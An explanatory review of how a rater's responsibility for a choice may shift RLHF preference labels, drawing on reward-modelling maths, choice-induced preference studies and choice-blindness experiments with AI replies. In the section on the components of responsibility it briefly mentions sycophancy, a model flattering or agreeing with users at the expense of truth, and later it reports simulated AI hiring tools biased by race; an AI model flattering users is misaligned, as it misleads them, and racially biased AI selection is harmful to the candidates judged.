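# How Responsibility for a Choice Changes Human Preference Labels for AI Outputs

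## Choosing and evaluating in human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, which most people find easier to recognise in a reply than to write down as a rule. Each judgement is recorded as a preference label, which either marks one output as better than another or gives a single output a score.

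People give these labels either as choosers, who select an output from two or more candidates, or as evaluators, who judge an output that another person or a system has selected. Responsibility framing refers to the features of a labelling task that make a rater feel more or less responsible for the choice of output. If changing the framing changes the labels, a model trained on them will learn something about the rater's role as well as the quality of the outputs.

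### From labels to a trained model

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of the method. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers discarded pairs marked as impossible to compare. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and named the result InstructGPT.

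Contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each prompt in a further set, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine outputs supplied 36 comparisons. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to an output for a given prompt. Finally, the language model answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored each output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

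When several people label the same outputs, the developer must also merge their judgements, for instance by majority vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts this as a separate step. He adds that some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data; the labels matter just as much in these methods.

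Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The reward model assigns scores r(a) and r(b) to two outputs, a and b, that answer the same request. It predicts that a rater will prefer a to b with probability P = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players predicting how often the stronger one wins. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

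Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the recorded labels and looking for scores that make them probable. The algorithm does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If 73% of labels favour one reply over another, the fitted gap between their scores tends towards about one point. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked probabilities predicted from such scores against held-out labels at Anthropic. They found the predictions very accurate for a model trained on helpfulness labels alone, and slightly under-confident for one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

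The formula has no term for whether the rater is choosing or evaluating. Suppose choosers prefer reply a 60% of the time and evaluators prefer it 40% of the time. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of both would give the two replies equal scores, even though each group favors a different reply.

### Three labelling situations

One invented example can illustrate all three. Somebody has had a cough for three weeks after a cold and asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor. The cautious reply says that an assistant cannot examine anyone and recommends an appointment. The direct reply says that such a cough usually clears up without treatment, but that fever, coughing up blood or shortness of breath would be reasons to see a doctor.

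In the first situation, a person in a conversation picks the reply. In Anthropic's early interface, a crowdworker wrote a message on any topic, saw two possible responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there, typically making about four such comparisons before it ended. The worker who asks about the cough is therefore responsible for both her choice and the exchange that follows. If she picks the direct reply, she can go on to ask about the fever, but if she picks the cautious one, which sends her elsewhere, she must find something else to ask. She may not have a cough, since Anthropic paid people to hold conversations and a worker can write a request without needing the answer. An ordinary chatbot user who sees two replies side by side is a clearer example of the request owner, the person who wrote the request and wanted the answer.

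An outsider who compares two replies is instead responsible for reading a stranger's wishes correctly and applying the instructions. Most of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers (26,584 of the 33,207 in the training set), while about 40 contractors supplied the labels. OpenAI asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt had intended, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who only reads a prompt may misjudge that intention. In the cough example, the outsider has to imagine who is asking, such as a healthy student or perhaps a heavy smoker of seventy. He still chooses between two replies, but his choice doesn't affect whether anyone sees a doctor.

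In the third situation, a rater scores a single reply that a person or a system has already selected. OpenAI's labellers did this when they rated the overall quality of InstructGPT's answers from 1 to 7. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common variants, a five-point scale and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's reply. In the cough example, the rater now sees only the direct answer. She is responsible for the accuracy of her score but not for the selection of the answer. She also doesn't see the cautious alternative, which makes this situation harder to compare with the other two. If she scores the direct answer generously, the reason might be that she did not select it or that she never saw the alternative.

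### Four components of responsibility

"Responsibility" bundles together at least four things:

- **Having made the selection.** The rater's own act settled which output won.
- **Owning the request.** The rater wrote it and wanted the answer.
- **Affecting what happens next.** The label changes something that the rater or another person will soon encounter, such as the next turn of a chat. Nearly every label may influence a future model, but that effect is remote and spread over thousands of labels.
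- **Answerability.** The rater expects to have to justify the judgement to someone else.

| Situation | Made the selection | Owns the request | Affects what happens next | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in a conversation picks the reply | Yes | Yes, if the person wanted the answer | Yes, the chat continues from the pick | Partly for a paid worker, hardly for an ordinary user |
| An outsider compares two replies | Yes | No | Only through later training | Often, to an employer |
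| A rater scores one selected reply | No | No for a hired rater, yes for a user | Only through later training | Often for a hired rater, hardly for a user |

The last column is the least certain because it depends more on management than on the interface. Anthropic's staff spot-checked their workers' writing but did not filter workers on the quality of their labels, so a worker had more reason to worry about a dull conversation than about an odd choice of reply. OpenAI screened and trained its labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Such checks lead workers to expect scrutiny, but expecting scrutiny is weaker than having to defend a particular label. Ordinary users don't face even that scrutiny. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts them with hired annotators, whom a company can monitor, and proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from the pattern of their past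 choices.

Any two rows of the table differ in more than one column, so a developer who finds that in-conversation labels and outsiders' labels disagree cannot tell from that alone whether ownership, consequences or answerability is the cause. Practical constraints also make these components hard to separate. Lambert lists an open question, which he traces to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the replies. Prompt writers may reward sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth, without noticing. But if they are not allowed to label, conversations of several turns become impractical to collect, because someone has to pick a reply before the chat can continue.

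### Constructed preferences

Whether raters choose or evaluate matters more if they don't have settled preferences about chatbot replies to report. They may instead have constructed preferences, which people form while answering, from whatever the task makes salient, rather than recall from memory. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea from behavioural science to AI feedback. In their account, the standard pipeline rests on three assumptions: each rater has a preference about an output, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They concentrate on the first two.

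Their supporting evidence includes two classic findings from decision research. People may choose option A over option B yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. They also make different decisions about a treatment depending on whether it is described as having a "90% survival rate" or the equivalent "10% mortality rate". Both findings come from other tasks. The first complicates the study of responsibility because it shows that choices and ratings can diverge even when people's sense of responsibility hasn't changed.

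If raters construct their preferences as they choose, the same person could label the same two replies about the cough differently depending on her position. As the request owner, she would think of her own symptoms and the nuisance of booking an appointment. As an outsider, she might first think of the worst case, in which the direct reply reassures a stranger who is seriously ill. If she expected to explain her choice to a supervisor, she would look for the reply that is easier to defend. The direction of the shift is much harder to predict, since a request owner might equally be more frightened than an outsider and want to hear that she should see a doctor. Instructions can also outweigh this effect. Anthropic told its workers that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be more humble and encourage people to seek expert advice, so a label in favour of the cautious reply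 might only show that the rater followed instructions.

Lambert raises a similar doubt in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, drawing on economic theory. The theorem that justifies representing a person's preferences by a single number applies only if those preferences are complete and consistent. He argues that labellers' preferences drift as they work and depend on context and framing.

In a small study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their preference in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one reply much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. This pattern would be expected if people work out weak preferences afresh each time, but inattention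 would produce it too. The participants' role also stayed the same in both sessions.

A reasonable defence of the usual practice is that if a person prefers reply a in 75% of contexts, 0.75 fairly describes a weak preference, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object when it follows features that the model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation, and they propose consistency tests to detect this. They also expect stable preferences wherever one reply is clearly better. Responsibility framing should therefore matter most for close or value-laden pairs, such as the two answers about the cough.

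### How direct the evidence is

To settle the matter, researchers would randomly assign people either to choose between AI outputs or only to evaluate a selection among the same outputs, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models. Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to October 2026 found no such experiment, although psychology journals or company reports may contain one.

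Three studies are relevant here, but all their participants were choosers, so none compares choosing with evaluating. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) has the closest design. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with wordings meant to steer people towards a particular formal model of preference, and each condition produced a separate dataset for reward learning. However, participants compared paths, not AI-written text. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) uses more relevant material. Participants read identical AI-generated texts with the models' names hidden, then selected a model, with the choice randomly framed around either personal use or beauty. The study can therefore show how framing affects choosers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI texts. The researchers then presented the rejected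 text as the one each person had picked, and 39 people missed all four of these swaps. This is direct evidence that labels on AI outputs can rest on weakly held preferences.

Anthropic's project incidentally had request writers and outsiders judge the same pairs of replies, because Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to review one another's conversations and rate each comparison. They report no agreement rate for these reviews, but they do report that workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, which made agreement a poor measure of a worker's quality. In a separate check on about 320 samples, Anthropic's researchers, who had not written the requests, agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's labellers, all outsiders, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement could be lower at Anthropic because request writers judge differently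 from outsiders, but it could also be lower because researchers judge differently from crowdworkers, or because the two companies used different prompts, models and workforces.

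## How choosing an output changes the rating it later receives

Of the four components of responsibility, psychologists have studied having made the selection the longest. Since 1956, they have tested whether choosing something makes people like it more. If it does, a chooser who later scores the reply she picked will tend to score it higher than she would have as an evaluator. Most of this research used household goods, art prints, holiday destinations or faces, so it applies to preference labels for AI outputs only by analogy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, however, participants chose between AI replies.

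### The free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of household goods, choose between two of them, and then rate the goods again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap "spread" and calculate it by adding the chosen item's rise to the rejected item's fall. If a kettle's rating rises from 5 to 6 after someone chooses it, and the rejected toaster's rating falls from 5 to 4.5, the spread is 1.5 points.

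The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and thoughts conflict. The kettle's faults and the toaster's attractions both conflict with the buyer's decision. The buyer can relieve the discomfort by thinking better of the kettle and worse of the toaster. A close decision should therefore produce more spread than an easy one, because it causes more discomfort.

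Self-perception theory, a rival account that doesn't rely on discomfort, holds that people often have only a vague sense of their own tastes and infer them from what they have done, much as they would infer a stranger's. Both theories predict choice-induced preference change, in which choosing an option really does make a person like it more or like the rejected option less. In the cough example, a woman who picks the direct reply gives up the safety of being told to see a doctor. Dissonance theory predicts that she would then play down that advantage, while self-perception theory predicts that she would conclude she must like direct answers.

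### What a choice reveals

For half a century, researchers treated spread as proof that choosing changes preferences. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. The result requires only that people's ratings and choices both partly reflect what they like, and that the ratings are imperfect. A choice then adds information about a preference that the first rating measured badly, and the second rating tends to agree with the choice.

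A worked example makes the problem easier to see. Suppose two replies have true values of 6 and 5 for a particular rater, meaning the average scores she would give them if she could rate them afresh many times. On the first occasion she happens to underrate the better reply, and both score 5. She then chooses between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks the better reply with probability σ(6 − 5) = 0.73 and the worse one with probability 0.27. When she rates them again, her scores will on average be 6 and 5. The chosen reply is therefore one point ahead if she picked the better one, and one point behind if she picked the worse one:

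expected gap = 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−1) = 0.46

The gap on the first rating was zero, so Brehm's method would record a spread of 0.46 points, even though her liking for the two replies never changed. If two replies with equal first scores have a true gap of g, the expected spread is g × (2σ(g) − 1). A true gap of two points gives an expected spread of about 1.52 points. The expected spread is zero if the replies are equally good or the rater chooses at random.

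In this example the average score of the rejected reply also rises, from 5 to 5.27, because she had underrated the better reply and sometimes rejects it. If she had instead overrated the worse reply, so that both replies first scored 6, both averages would fall. With equal numbers of the two cases, the chosen reply gains 0.23 points on average and the rejected reply loses 0.23, which is the pattern dissonance theory predicts.

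Brehm's experiment and some later versions included a control group that rated the items twice without choosing between them, so the researchers could not know which item these people would have picked. To compare the groups, they measured how much the gap grew between the item with the higher first rating and the other item, and they excluded choosers who had picked the other item, about 25% on average. The remaining choosers had all picked the item they first rated higher, while the control group still included people who would have picked the other one.

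Chen and Risen found the same error in an experiment on four-year-olds. Each child chose between two stickers they had rated equally, A and B, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one, C. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the original researchers concluded that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But children should pick the rejected sticker only about a third of the time even if their tastes are stable. Three stickers can be ranked in six orders. A child who picks A over B has probably ruled out three of them, and C ranks above B in two of the three that remain.

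If users score the AI replies they picked higher than outsiders score the same replies, it is easy to assume that picking raised the users' scores. It may have, but the users may also have picked those replies because the replies already suited them.

### Rating twice before choosing

Chen and Risen proposed a control that changes only the order of the tasks. One group rates, chooses and rates again, as in Brehm's experiment, while another group rates twice and then chooses. The researchers use the second group's choice to sort its items into chosen and rejected, and calculate how far the ratings of chosen and rejected items spread apart from the first rating to the second.

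In the worked example, the group that chooses last would also show a spread of 0.46, because its choices reflect the same true gap. Choosing cannot have caused any of this spread, since these participants gave their second ratings before they chose. If choosing pushes the ratings a further 0.3 points apart, the group that chooses between the two ratings will show a spread of 0.76, and subtracting 0.46 recovers the 0.3. The method depends on the choice being equally informative in both groups.

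Chen and Risen had 80 University of Chicago students rank 15 art prints twice. The critical choice, between the prints a student had first ranked seventh and ninth, came between the two rankings for one group and after both for the control group. The average spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed their data in the older way, dropping students in the first group who had picked the ninth-ranked print but keeping the whole control group, they got a significant result (p = 0.046) that looked like preference change.

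In the second ranking, students who later chose the ninth print moved it up and the seventh print down. This counts against the objection that the first ranking had itself created dissonance, because students reducing that dissonance should have defended their first ranking by moving the seventh print up and the ninth down. The two groups' choices also disagreed with their first rankings about equally often (30% and 28% of the time), which suggests that the choices were similarly informative.

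The stakes in this experiment were low, because each student made 12 choices and would take home only one of the chosen posters. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive whichever print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Roughly half of the spread therefore appeared even when the choice came too late to cause it. The other half might be real preference change, and the higher stakes might have helped to produce it, but the two experiments alone cannot establish either.

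### The size of the effect

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, used simulations to test how closely the artefact could mimic real preference change. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences for 80 items and added random noise to each rating. Across 10,000 simulated experiments, ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected ones. This spread was clear after difficult choices and almost absent after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had long read as support for dissonance theory.

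The finer details also matched. When the simulated choice was between two attractive items, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern because people need to justify rejecting something good or choosing something bad, but in the simulation random error produced it. People have often overrated the items they first rate highly, so those ratings tend to fall the next time, and low first ratings tend to rise for the opposite reason.

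In the simulations, error in the first rating enlarged the artefact, because two items with the same score could then have very different true values. Error in the second rating hid those differences, and error in the choice made the choice less informative. The artefact was therefore largest when ratings were moderately noisy and choices were fairly reliable. The small repeat-labelling study described earlier showed that judgements of AI replies are noisy, so a free-choice experiment on chatbot replies would need a control for this artefact, especially for close pairs.

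Once researchers corrected for it, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and estimated an effect of d = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small. An earlier meta-analysis of free-choice studies, most of them uncorrected, had reported 0.61. One of the four corrected studies, *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010), had people choose either before or after their second rating while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Its abstract reports "strong evidence" that choosing changed both their ratings and activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward. Izuma and Murayama, who both worked on that study, later noted that its effect on ratings was significant only in a one-tailed test, which is a less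 demanding standard.

The best estimate now comes from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which combined a much larger set of 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using versions of the experiment designed to avoid the artefact. It found an effect of d = 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that selective publication had produced it. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of this size puts the average person in one group above about 66% of the other. The estimate falls inside Izuma and Murayama's wide interval and well below the earlier 0.61, so older studies seem to have overestimated a real effect.

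How long the effect lasts is less clear. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) retested people about three years after they had chosen between holiday destinations, and other researchers have cited the study as evidence of lasting change. Izuma and Murayama are doubtful because the control choices took place three years after the original ones. People's choices might have become more or less noisy in that time, which would make the artefact differ between the two conditions. For preference labels, the short-term effect matters more, since a rater usually picks a reply and scores it in one sitting.

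### A null result with lotteries

One large experiment, reported in *Does choice change preferences?*, found that choosing had no effect on preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) designed the experiment to isolate the effect of choosing itself, used real money, and registered their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. Participants first made eight choices between a "target" lottery, such as a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, and an alternative. The alternative was plainly worse for one group, for instance because its top prize was 20 pence lower, and plainly better for the other. Anyone who preferred more money would therefore choose all the targets in the first group and reject them all in the second, so the researchers could assign choices at random without deceiving anyone.

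Each participant then chose between every target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. The lottery above, for example, was paired with one offering a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. If choosing creates liking, people who had earlier chosen the targets should have picked them more often. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. A separate group that had never seen the targets picked them 6.06 times. The researchers found no effect among the harder decisions either. Screen position had a larger effect, as people chose the target about 3.6 percentage points more often when it appeared on the right.

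Chance is unlikely to explain why Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result conflicts with the meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues, which estimated an effect of d = 0.40. Alós-Ferrer and Granic planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size, d = 0.2. They ended up with slightly fewer usable participants than planned, but they would still have been very likely to detect an effect of 0.40.

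The more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. In a typical free-choice experiment, a person gives up one thing she likes to get another. Someone who takes the lottery with the larger prize gives up nothing, so she has no dissonance to reduce. She also learns nothing about her tastes, because almost anybody would have done the same. Alós-Ferrer and Granic treat choices involving trade-offs as a separate question that their experiment did not address. Their lotteries also had exact prizes and probabilities, so people had less room to construct preferences than they would with paintings or holidays. They measured later choices, whereas free-choice experiments usually measure later ratings. A small change in liking can raise a rating without reversing a choice.

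Some AI labelling tasks are more like the lotteries than others. If one reply gives the correct date of a battle and the other gives the wrong date, choosing the correct one involves no sacrifice and reveals little about the rater. Choosing between the cautious and direct replies about the cough involves a trade-off with no agreed scale for weighing it, so the free-choice studies are the better guide. But the estimate of 0.40 comes from other kinds of objects and is not a forecast for AI replies.

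### When a computer makes the choice

Researchers can also remove the artefact by making the choice uninformative while letting people believe that it expresses their taste. In *Do decisions shape preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people rate holiday destinations before and after a "blind" choice. According to Izuma and Murayama, participants believed they were choosing between two destinations shown too briefly to read, but the screen showed only nonsense strings, for two milliseconds. Their choices could not reflect any preference for the destinations, yet they later gave higher ratings to the ones they believed they had picked. Their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

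This is the closest comparison in the free-choice literature to one between choosers and evaluators, because people in the computer condition rated something a system had selected. However, the evidence is fairly weak, since the result was significant only in a one-tailed test. The computer also chose at random, unlike most systems that select replies for evaluation. Raters may assume that such a system chose a reply for its quality, which could raise or lower their scores for reasons unrelated to their own responsibility.

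*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) used a similar blind choice with computer-generated faces. Twenty people rated 240 faces on an eight-point scale, then tried to pick the face they preferred from pairs they supposedly saw for a fraction of a second. Their ratings of the "chosen" faces rose, while their ratings of the unchosen faces stayed about the same. Other participants, asked to pick the face they did not prefer or the rounder face, showed no such effect. The absence of an effect is weak evidence, since each of the first two experiments had only 20 people. Still, this result and the lottery result would both make sense if a choice changed liking only when it appeared to express a preference.

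If this carries over to AI feedback, the effect would depend on what the labelling question asks. Picking the reply she prefers could make a rater like it more, but picking the reply with more spelling mistakes probably would not. Telling raters that their role was smaller than they thought may not undo the effect. In another of Nakamura and Kawabata's experiments, the change in ratings persisted after people learned that their choices had been random.

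Outside the laboratory, selection is rarely random. A supervisor who hired an employee might rate him more highly than a colleague who inherited him would, but she may have hired him because she already thought well of him, and she may know more about his strengths from the interview. A higher rating alone would not show that hiring him changed her opinion, just as a user's higher score for a reply she picked would not show that picking it changed hers.

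College admissions provide a cleaner comparison because colleges make some of the decisions. Izuma and Murayama describe a study in which Sonja Lyubomirsky and Lee Ross tracked high-school seniors' opinions of colleges. The seniors lowered their ratings of colleges that had rejected them, and happier students did so more strongly. The artefact cannot explain this drop, because a college's decision reveals nothing about an applicant's preferences. People's ratings can therefore change after someone else makes the selection, at least when the result matters to them.

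### From one choice to later ones

Most free-choice experiments measure only how much people like the two items they chose between. A professional labeller may judge hundreds of replies in a week, so it also matters whether choosing one reply changes her view of similar ones. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, argue that choosing an option does change how people view similar options. In their model, a person has preferences about attributes, such as the bitterness of beer, and judges each option by how closely its attributes match those preferences. After each choice, the preferences shift to make the same choice more likely next time.

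Hornsby and Love's model is mathematically very similar to reward modelling. With two options, it predicts choices in the same way as the Bradley-Terry model. It then adjusts the person's preferences to reduce the same quantity that developers minimise when they train a reward model. In effect, it describes people as being trained on their own choices. In a simulation of 10,000 choices between two types of option, the chooser began with no strong preference and ended with a strong one, and chance in the early choices determined which type it came to prefer.

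The idea was also tested on people. In one experiment, participants designed a toy robot and later preferred unfamiliar patterns that turned out to be on its back. In another, they chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidates liked cats or dogs. They became more likely to agree with a political view that their candidate later revealed, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. Because they learned of the view only after voting, it could not have been the reason for their choice.

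If labellers behave this way, someone who happens to favour direct replies early in a shift could gradually develop a taste for directness. Her labels would become more consistent, which might improve her score on a quality check, but part of that consistency would come from the order in which she saw the replies. A person who only scored selected replies would have fewer choices to learn from. Hornsby and Love did not study AI outputs, and a labeller following detailed instructions may drift less than someone voting for a candidate who loves cats.

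### Defending a reply that one rejected

The experiments with blind choices rely on people accepting a choice they never made. In a more striking version, called *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choices. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected, and participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases.

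The human experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, which Wenbin Wu published in March 2026, applied this method to AI replies. Wu recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific and asked each of them to choose between replies in 20 pairs from Anthropic's published preference data. After each of 10 choices, participants saw one reply on its own and had to justify picking it. Four of those ten times, it was the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." They could not go back and compare the two.

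Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The confidence interval for the 91% that drew no objection runs from 86.2% to 94.2%, which is probably too narrow because it treats the trials as independent even though each person supplied four. The objections came from 11 people. Nine others never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it and kept quiet, or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious, so the 91% measures failure to object more directly than failure to notice.

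The written justifications show more about what people were doing. Wu sorted them with the help of AI raters and checked the results by hand:

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: it fits the reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that the displayed reply lacked |
| Accepted: it fits the rejected reply on the screen | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the displayed reply contained |
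| Generic: it could fit either reply | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| Detected: the person objected to the swap | 9.0% | A complaint that this was not the answer selected |

Only the accepted justifications clearly show people defending a reply they had rejected. One participant had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The substituted answer described Lucifer as a planet, the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The recall justifications suggest that many other people relied on memory and barely read the substituted answer. The generic justifications may reflect a wish to finish quickly as much as choice blindness.

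The swaps may have been easier to miss because many of the paired replies were probably close in quality. Participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. Wu acknowledges that asking for a written justification could also have shifted the result in either direction, since it might make people read more carefully or just make them write something. Labellers usually don't read that carefully or write justifications, and many labelling interfaces keep both replies visible.

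Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences as well as concealing them, but the evidence for this comes from other tasks. Johansson et al. (2013) swapped photographs of faces, and participants' later choices shifted towards the faces they had been led to believe they chose. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot easily explain that result, because participants had originally rejected those faces and their true preferences should have led them to do so again. In the experiment on AI replies, nobody rated the replies or chose between them a second time, so it is unknown whether accepting a swapped reply made anyone like it more. The swap didn't change the labels, because participants had already made their selections.

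To learn whether responsibility mattered, Wu would have needed to present the same replies to some participants as another person's choice. People can usually find something good to say about a reply when a task asks them to, whoever picked it. Suppose 21% of participants praised the content of a rejected reply when they believed they had chosen it. If 21% also praised it when they believed a stranger had chosen it, believing the choice was their own would explain none of the praise. If only 10% praised it as a stranger's choice, that belief would explain about half. Without this comparison, the experiment shows that people will often accept and sometimes defend an AI reply they had rejected, but it cannot show that they do so because they think they chose it.

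## How judging someone else's selection differs from defending one's own

A rater may like a reply more after picking it, but her role could also alter her labels in two ways earlier, while she is still deciding. An evaluator has to decide whether to object to someone else's selection, while a chooser may consider which reply she could most easily defend as well as which is best.

The evidence on both processes comes from tasks other than preference labelling. Research on evaluators is closer to labelling, because participants checked answers that came, or seemed to come, from an AI. But those answers were either right or wrong, whereas both replies about the cough might be acceptable. Research on choosers used gambles, ice cream, earphones and imaginary doctors.

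### Checking an AI's suggestion

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied pre-annotation, in which an AI suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. A typical screen showed a company's emissions for 2020 as 533, "according to the AI", and asked whether this was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control where errors appeared and of what kind.

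Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven. Four of these seven came with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one, so accepting every suggestion would score 43% and rejecting every one would score 57%. Participants got about 67% right.

Participants caught more errors when they could find them by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counted as valid. In addition, 79% of participants rejected a correct suggestion because recognising it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

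Errors in medical advice are more like the rule-based errors than the swapped digits. If the direct reply about the cough left out an important warning sign, nothing on the screen would contradict it. A rater without medical training would have to notice the omission.

Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show that the suggestions caused the mistakes. People might have misread the hardest tables just as often if they had filled in the figures themselves. A hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues did include a comparison without suggestions. In it, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that favoured candidates of particular races. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but when the AI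 was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time. The recommendations therefore changed what people chose. However, these participants were still selecting candidates, so they were closer to choosers with an adviser than to evaluators of a finished selection.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether the effort of objecting matters, by requiring a random half of participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions overall, so they let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. A labelling interface that requires a written reason only for low scores would similarly make objecting take more effort, and could raise scores without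 making them less accurate on average.

Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but they did not do meaningfully better than the others. The prize may have been too small or too unlikely, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could. Earning money for accuracy is also different from having to explain a judgement to someone, so this result is only weak evidence about answerability. It also made no meaningful difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which counts against the idea that evaluators decide early on whether to trust a system and then stop checking.

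Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views rejected more suggestions, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors pass. This pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But suspicion suited this task, where most of the scored suggestions were wrong. If most replies are sound, as they may be when a capable model selects them, the same suspicion could make a rater less accurate.

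### How much evidence is enough

An evaluator who accepts more suggestions may be examining them less well, or she may examine them just as well and demand less proof. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It uses a person's hit rate, H, which is how often she says yes when yes is right, and her false alarm rate, F, which is how often she says yes when yes is wrong:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

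c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart. Her criterion, c, is how much evidence she wants before she says yes.

Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0.5. She says yes in 50% of the cases where yes is correct and 16% of the cases where it is wrong. If her criterion falls by 0.34 and her sensitivity stays the same, these rates rise to 63% and 25%, so she makes fewer omissions and more false alarms. With equal numbers of both cases, her accuracy rises only from 67% to 69%, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss the change in her errors.

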